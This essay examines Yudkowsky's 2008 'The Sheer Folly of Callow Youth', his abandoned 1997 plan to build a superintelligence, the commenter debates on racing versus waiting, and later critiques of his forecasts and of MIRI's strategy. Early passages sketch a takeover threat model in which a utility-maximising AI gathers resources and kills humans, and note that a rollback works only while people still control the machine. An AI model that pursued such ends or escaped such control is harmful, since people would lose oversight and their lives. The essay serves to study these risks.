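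This mattered because the word "goal" had misled him. People who talk about an AI's goals easily imagine someone who might realise that a goal is foolish or that the programmers meant something else, but nobody expects a physical effect to do that. He now pictured an AI as a machine that takes in information, predicts the outcome of each possible action, and carries out the action whose outcome scores highest on a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. With a different utility function, the same machine would steer the world toward a different outcome, and nothing in the process checks whether the function is a good one.

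In 2001 he was unsure whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips, and he recommended Friendly AI mainly as a precaution. Later he concluded that his own 1997 design would "definitely, no two ways about it, pointlessly wipe out the human species". As far as the design was coherent at all, he thought it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

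He doesn't explain how he got from the design to the tools, but the step is easy to reconstruct. An AI looking for its true goal can prepare by gathering what would help with almost any goal, such as matter, energy and computing power. If it never finds that goal by logic alone, it never stops preparing. People are made of matter it could use, and its goals give it no reason to spare them.

A commenter, Roko, objected that not every mind is an optimization process in this sense. He thought his own mind was not, and he saw no evidence that minds which redesign themselves tend to become maximisers of a fixed utility function. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not such maximisers but added that "the insight is the insight". Roko's objection counts against applying the picture to every possible AI. It is a weaker defence of the 1997 design, which is dangerous if that one machine gathers resources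 without limit, even if other minds would not.

### "I'm not ready"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he decided to stop in late 2002. He tried not to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused to take comfort in having had no code to run, since he had proposed and intended to build a superintelligence, and he thought that was bad enough.

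He concluded that he had to say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet." He found this hard partly because people in the field gave credit for writing code, or at least for being ready to write it once they had funding. Someone who wanted to build a general AI but was still working out how had no recognised place. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in the comments that working this out was simply theoretical AI research, which plenty of academics did. Yudkowsky answered that the people doing it no longer expected to end up building a general AI.

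The other obstacle was that he had never felt that failure was possible. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but does not wear a seat belt. He had believed that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but also that if people survived until the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he started working on Friendly AI, he did not really believe that he could fail. In 2002, he realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he had good intentions and the best project in the world.

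The written record supports this order of events better than it supports the exact date. Yudkowsky clearly still favored pressing ahead in June 2001. He had changed his position by 29 December 2004, when he told another AI developer in a mailing-list message that "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate". The more precise date of late 2002 comes only from his memory. One reader recalled most of the change happening about a year earlier, and being relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. That reader may have been thinking of when Yudkowsky took up safety, which did come earlier.

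Another reader quoted a message of his from 9 December 2002 and asked whether he had written it before or after the realisation. In it he said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and offered his ideas to anyone who could find at least $100 million a year. But he thought humanity was not attentive enough to support such projects, and added that "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting more powerful. If he wrote this after the realisation, he still felt that time was short even though he had given up the plan to start coding.

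### The rule

He concluded in the 2008 essay that "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." People can use vague ideas while they look for better ones, but they should not act on them when the stakes are this high, even if those ideas are the best anyone has. The understanding required depends on the problem, and it doesn't shrink because the builders are short of time or talent or have excellent reasons to hurry.

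His main argument for the rule is that people cannot tell how much harm their ignorance might do. Alchemists poisoned themselves because they did not know enough to recognize the danger. Similarly, the 1997 plan depended on the chance that a hurried superintelligence would go wrong. He had given reasons for tolerating the risk of a basic mistake, but he had no idea how large that risk was, because estimating it required the knowledge he was proposing to do without.

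In the message of December 2004, Yudkowsky roughly described what would be good enough. He would use only algorithms whose success he could explain, and fit them all into a complete theory. He would avoid letting the AI modify itself in ways that were only probably safe. He would start it only if he could make "some kind of very strong prediction" about its effects. In 1999 he had argued that nobody could predict what a superintelligence would do. By 2004 he said he had talked that way when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him.

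The rule doesn't account for the danger of waiting. If someone else starts a nanowar or builds a dangerous AI in the meantime, a good reason for waiting will not save anyone either. The rule is therefore convincing only if a hurried attempt is almost certain to fail, so that giving it up loses nothing. Much of the argument in the comments was about whether failure is that certain.

### The objections of 2008

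Some commenters thought he was asking for more certainty than any technology can offer. One, Alex U, argued that the same reasoning could have delayed the water wheel, since nobody can prove that an invention won't lead to disaster, and that the cautious would theorise until someone heedless went ahead. Another compared Yudkowsky to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life and then writing it down.

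Nick Tarleton replied that the novelist's approach would sound much better if a bad novel could destroy the world. Engineers can work without full knowledge because they usually survive their failures and learn from them. When a water wheel breaks, someone can build a better one, but nobody gets a second try after a superintelligence has killed everyone. This objection doesn't apply to experiments with weaker systems that people can still switch off. Another commenter suggested building in a way to roll the AI back if something went wrong, but that works only if people still control the machine after the mistake. *Creating Friendly AI* had already warned against counting on that control.

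The AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, made a more practical case in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He expected Yudkowsky's group to probably finish too late to matter, because it was small, had set itself a harder problem than its rivals, and allowed itself fewer methods. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if that meant an AI that would "only probably kill us".

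Yudkowsky answered that working on friendliness already means working on how to build an AI, because friendliness can't be added to a finished one. This answers only half of Legg's first point. A theory of the whole machine can still contain mistakes that nobody notices until they try to build it, and Yudkowsky said his past failures had so far kept him from writing code. About the race, he said people have to stop thinking about their rivals and time pressure before they can see what the problem requires. That may be good advice for a researcher, but it doesn't show that waiting improves the odds.

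An invented example shows what they disagreed about. Suppose that a team that hurries is sure to finish first. If it takes its time, it has a 10% chance of finishing first with an AI that is 90% likely to be safe, and otherwise a careless rival wins with an AI that is 1% likely to be safe. The chance of a good outcome from waiting is then:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.099

Hurrying is better if the hurried AI has more than about a 10% chance of being safe, so the team should hurry if Legg's partial precautions could raise that chance to 30%. If the precautions could raise it only to 0.1%, waiting is about a hundred times better, even though the careful team will probably lose the race.

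Vladimir Nesov, who defended Yudkowsky, thought the chance was tiny because he thought human morality was too complex for an AI to come to share by accident. He compared safety to a secret key of 150 bits, each of them a 0 or a 1. Someone who knows 100 of the bits still has about a million billion possible keys left. Finding ten more bits at the last minute cuts that to about a trillion, which makes a correct guess a thousand times more likely but still hopeless.

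Nesov would use a plan that he knew had a 1% chance of success if doom were otherwise 99.9% likely. But he thought nobody could reach even 1% without understanding the problem far better than people did then. So he and Legg disagreed about facts, mainly about whether partial precautions help a little or hardly at all. The key illustrates the second possibility well, but it isn't evidence that AI works that way.

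A commenter called Yvain argued that Yudkowsky already knew more about friendliness than rivals who had never thought about it, so he should continue his research only until the last moment at which he could still beat them. Yudkowsky seemed to have no plans to stop until he was fully satisfied, so Yvain inferred that he had a low opinion of his competitors. Carl Shulman agreed that the danger from a more reckless rival can justify taking fewer precautions, but warned that people are biased when they use this argument.

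Yudkowsky replied that he was not much afraid of such competitors. He admitted that he was generalising "from one data point", his own past, which he took as a measure of how able someone could be and still rush ahead. He thought anyone more capable would see the danger and slow down, as he had, while the rest would waste their time on vague ideas that did not work. He called this the last thread on which everyone's fate hung. His own history supports it only weakly, since he began working on AI morality in 2000 and still wanted to rush ahead for about two more years. A later commenter, William Quixote, added that very intelligent people can be willing to risk other people's lives, and that those who are unwilling may work for institutions that push them to do it anyway.

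## How readers have used the essay

"The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" never drew much discussion. On LessWrong, which now hosts Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias, it has 18 comments and a vote score of about 90. In the same series, "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" has 130 comments and "The Level Above Mine" has 358. The posts just before the essay drew similarly few comments, with 33 on "Raised in Technophilia" (Yudkowsky, 2008) and 20 on "A Prodigy of Refutation".

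*Seq Rerun The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, written for readers rereading the posts in order, summed up the essay by saying that Yudkowsky's big mistake was that "he took a mysterious view of morality". Later readers have been less interested in morality than in what the episode implies about Yudkowsky's judgment and about whether building AI is wise at all. Most of them get the history from his older documents or from the institute, and few cite the essay itself. Carlsmith does, and so did Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, in *Selfishness, preference falsification, and AI alignment* (October 2021).

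### Evidence about his judgment

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought the post had frightened many readers because of who wrote it, since it contained few new arguments. Two months later, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about it for a long time. He worried that exaggerated fear would draw effort away from other dangers and make people needlessly anxious. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely high.

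Garfinkel's two clearest examples come from the years the essay looks back on, though he took them from documents written at the time. In a text he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and Garfinkel read him as expecting human extinction to follow by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his team's AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel added later, more debatable cases. In 2008, for instance, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that could reprogram itself and would need little computing power. Garfinkel thought that the huge amounts of computing power and data behind later progress counted against this.

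He called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also saw around a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something.

A MIRI employee who replied at length accepted that Yudkowsky had been wrong about when nanotechnology would come, but said he was not much further off than Eric Drexler, the field's best-known theorist. The employee was less sure that Yudkowsky had predicted extinction. Yudkowsky had written of the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse", which might just mean that somebody would misuse the technology. *The Plan to Singularity* supports Garfinkel on this point, because in it Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world unless somebody intervened.

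The AI dates are harder to score. The 2010 date in the plan was a deadline. The 2001 figure was a real forecast, although it was presented as only a guess that depended heavily on funding. In 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a seed AI would rise far above the human level. One critic in the comments on Garfinkel's post listed this among his failures, but another commenter, writing in about 2023, thought it was one of his successes. That commenter guessed that the 1999 estimate implied a chance of about 15% that such an AI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, when almost everyone else would have said zero and the most thoughtful perhaps 1%. The forecast that looks worst is the one about his own team, because he was much too confident that a handful of people with an untested design could do the job in under ten years.

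One commenter doubted that anyone should hold the nanotechnology forecast against Yudkowsky, because if he had been right, everyone would be dead and nobody could check. Another replied with a hypothetical in which terrorists have tied you up beside your friend Eli, who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of going off each minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, Eli notices the light fixture and says that it is probably a bomb too. If he had been right about the first device, the chance of surviving even ten minutes would have been one in 1,024, so your survival is strong evidence that he was wrong. The first commenter conceded the point. The forecast also failed in a way that can be checked without this argument, because the machines did not appear by 2010, and people would probably have had some time to notice them before a war.

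#### Youth and disavowal

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made these forecasts, and he asks readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. One defender compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high school essay. Garfinkel later rejected the comparison. He replied that plenty of teenagers have foolish opinions, but very few decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

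Garfinkel has the stronger argument here. Yudkowsky was asking people for money based on his forecasts, and he expected the result to decide humanity's future. Disavowing a wrong forecast doesn't remove it from anyone's record, but Yudkowsky's disavowal can still be a reason to trust him more now if he worked out why he had been wrong and changed how he makes predictions.

One commenter complained that Yudkowsky had neither owned up to his early predictions nor explained what he had learned from them. On 28 June 2022 a MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky had written 20,000 words about his change of mind, listed "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" as one of the pieces, and asked what further error Yudkowsky was supposed to write about.

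Garfinkel had already considered those posts. He read them as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about misaligned AI, not why his forecasts went wrong. He is right about the essay, whose main corrections concern the nature of morality and the use of vague ideas. It mentions nanotechnology only as a reason to hurry and gives no date, so it contains no forecast for Yudkowsky to take back. The date he had guessed elsewhere was still more than a year away when the essay appeared in September 2008.

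He came closer to an admission in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written largely as a dialogue. He quotes the dates of "a certain teenaged futurist", treats them as plainly wrong, and gives his younger self credit for having noticed. He adds that hardly anyone in 1999 attached probabilities to such forecasts. He acknowledges the mistake but doesn't say how much it should lower confidence in what he predicts now, which is what Garfinkel wanted to know.

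The essay also contains evidence that Garfinkel could have used but didn't. In his 1997 argument, Yudkowsky treated a chain of guesses as nearly a proof and planned his life around it, even though a member of his own mailing list could point to the gap. But the argument doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, that he is drawn to predictions of doom. He made the opposite mistake about AI, because he was sure that a superintelligence would be too intelligent to go wrong. He was drawn to dramatic conclusions and held them too firmly, which explains both errors.

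#### What pioneers can expect

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel's post went much too far. Yudkowsky had been among the first to see that advanced AI might be dangerous, and Ngo argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who are early to new ideas. He added that most people with cleaner records had never made a large claim. Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb, and thought he had been one of the best people in the world to listen to on AI risk between 2004 and 2014. Both agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident.

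Garfinkel replied that being early with an idea is different from judging well how likely it is to be true. Some people are early because they are too easily convinced. He gave the example that the first person to take seriously the theory that covid escaped from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is correct. A commenter added that nobody can yet score the prediction that AI will kill everyone. Many researchers have come to share Yudkowsky's worry, which is some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than a forecast that has come true.

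Ngo's other argument was that the exact probabilities matter less than people think. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, disagreed, and gave the example of money for preventing pandemics that could wipe out humanity. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, preventing such a pandemic achieves little, so the value of the work is proportional to the chance that AI doesn't:

- 99.99% chance of doom from AI: 1 − 0.9999 = 0.0001
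- 50% chance of doom from AI: 1 − 0.50 = 0.50

The same work is worth 5,000 times as much on the second estimate. A donor who simply adopted Yudkowsky's number would move almost all the money to AI. (Shah had heard the 99.99% second-hand, and others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was nearer 95%, which would still make the difference tenfold.)

Ngo answered that nobody should adopt the number. A donor should correct for the overconfidence and then treat Yudkowsky as one adviser among several. Suppose that an organisation is valuable only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, that he thinks this is 90% likely, and that everyone else thinks it is 10% likely. A donor who halves his confidence and gives him 30% of the say gets

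0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about twice the 0.10 the donor would get by ignoring him. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in such decisions.

Shah objected that the calculation leaves out how much the work would achieve if Yudkowsky were right. By the same method, no project could look more than about nine times as valuable to its supporters as to a critic who gives it a 10% chance, but in practice such estimates can differ by factors of thousands. Shah's objection to the calculation is sound. Ngo's broader advice doesn't depend on the calculation. He suggests drawing on several views of the world and giving each the most influence where, according to that view, the stakes are highest. But anyone who follows this advice still has to decide how much influence to give Yudkowsky's view, and his record is relevant to that decision.

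Garfinkel later admitted that he had not weighed Yudkowsky's failures against his many years of thought about AI, so the post's main claim about deference lacked support. He said he should have either defended the claim or presented the post as "some evidence" about reliability. He explained that a few years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists, and had come away thinking that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. For the post, he used the first examples that came to mind, then realised he couldn't show they were typical. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. The early documents support that narrower claim for the period they cover, but they can't show how much of the bias remained twenty years later.

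### The race to build it safely

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI says it first tried to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and turned to the problem of making AI safe around 2003. The reasoning matches the essay, and the date is close to the late 2002 that Yudkowsky remembers. But MIRI's account simplifies the record, which shows the institute working on safety while still hurrying to reach such AI for two or three years.

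After Yudkowsky began taking safety seriously, he still planned for his institute to build AI. Garfinkel quotes a page for would-be programmers, from 2005 or earlier, in which Yudkowsky wrote that the institute planned to use a deeper theory of AI than the one he had published. He wrote that the theory might let the project manage with fewer people, but that they would "have to be brilliant". In 2008, the year of the essay, he still expected AI to come from a team in a basement.

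The ambition then faded slowly. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, described its new bylaws in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*. The purposes they listed included research, advice and, "as necessary", building a smarter-than-human AI. Muehlhauser hoped that it would not be necessary. In its fundraising appeal of late 2017, MIRI still counted on some careful project to build an AI of limited abilities, just powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger. According to the 2024 update, MIRI did not make an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI its top priority until 2023.

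Yudkowsky gave up the unsafe plan at least ten years before his institute gave up the idea that it might have to build a superintelligence itself. This is consistent with the rule he drew from the episode, which covers when to build a superintelligence but not who should build it. Someone who accepts the rule and thinks most other developers never will has a reason to want to be the one who builds the superintelligence.

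Wei Dai, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since the early 2000s, criticizes this later plan in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). As of around 2013, the plan was for a small group to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. Dai thinks it was a bad plan even given what people knew at the time, because such a group could run into safety problems too obscure for it to notice.

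That is close to Yudkowsky's own lesson, applied to his later work. In 1997 he had no doubts about an argument with a large hole in it. A team that has studied the problem for years can be in the same position when it decides it is ready, because its members can check only for mistakes they have thought of. Yudkowsky was right to conclude "I'm not ready" in 2002, but waiting until ready works only if builders can tell when they are.

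The discussion that followed was partly about what counts as a race. One participant who favors fast technical work on safe AI said that by racing they meant getting there as soon as possible, not beating anyone else. They had signed a public statement on superintelligence that OpenAI had not. They added that even very successful regulation would only provide more time, so the lasting solution had to be technical. Racing in this sense removes the pressure that comes from fearing a rival, but a team that goes as fast as it can still has less time to discover the problems Wei Dai is worried about.

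Another reader asked whether people would feel safer with an official project than with a secret one. The reader imagined a consortium of democracies building an AI, with the usual lobbying and unfairness, while a group of "rebel nerds" builds one in a basement and tells it to poll everyone on Earth and obey the majority. The second AI might follow public opinion more closely, but nobody would have agreed to let the group try. In *The Plan to Singularity*, the young Yudkowsky had answered this kind of worry by naming himself as the person who should decide. He doesn't reconsider that answer in the essay, because the mistake he describes there is a failure of understanding, and even a group that understood everything would still have to explain why the choice was theirs.

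### Building on partial understanding

The essay's rule applies to other developers as much as to Yudkowsky. In November 2021 a commenter cited the essay under Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. Prosaic alignment means making AI safe when people build it with roughly the machine-learning methods they already have, without first finding a new theory of intelligence. These methods adjust millions or billions of numbers in a network until it performs well, and the network's makers may not know how it produces its answers.

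This is the wrong way to build a superintelligence by the standard Yudkowsky set in 2004, when he wanted to use only algorithms whose success he could explain. A supporter of prosaic work can reply that researchers learn by testing their methods on weaker systems, and that they will have to deal with whatever kind of AI companies build. Waiting for a complete theory may mean having nothing to offer when the first dangerous system arrives. Shane Legg made a similar case to Yudkowsky in 2008. The reply is a persuasive reason to do the research, but it justifies building the dangerous system only if methods that work on weak systems also work on strong ones.

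Yudkowsky's rule was about superintelligence, so a company can build weaker models that it only partly understands without breaking the rule. But if those models are safe mainly because they are limited, each gain in ability makes them less safe. The company then needs to understand them better before it makes them much more capable.
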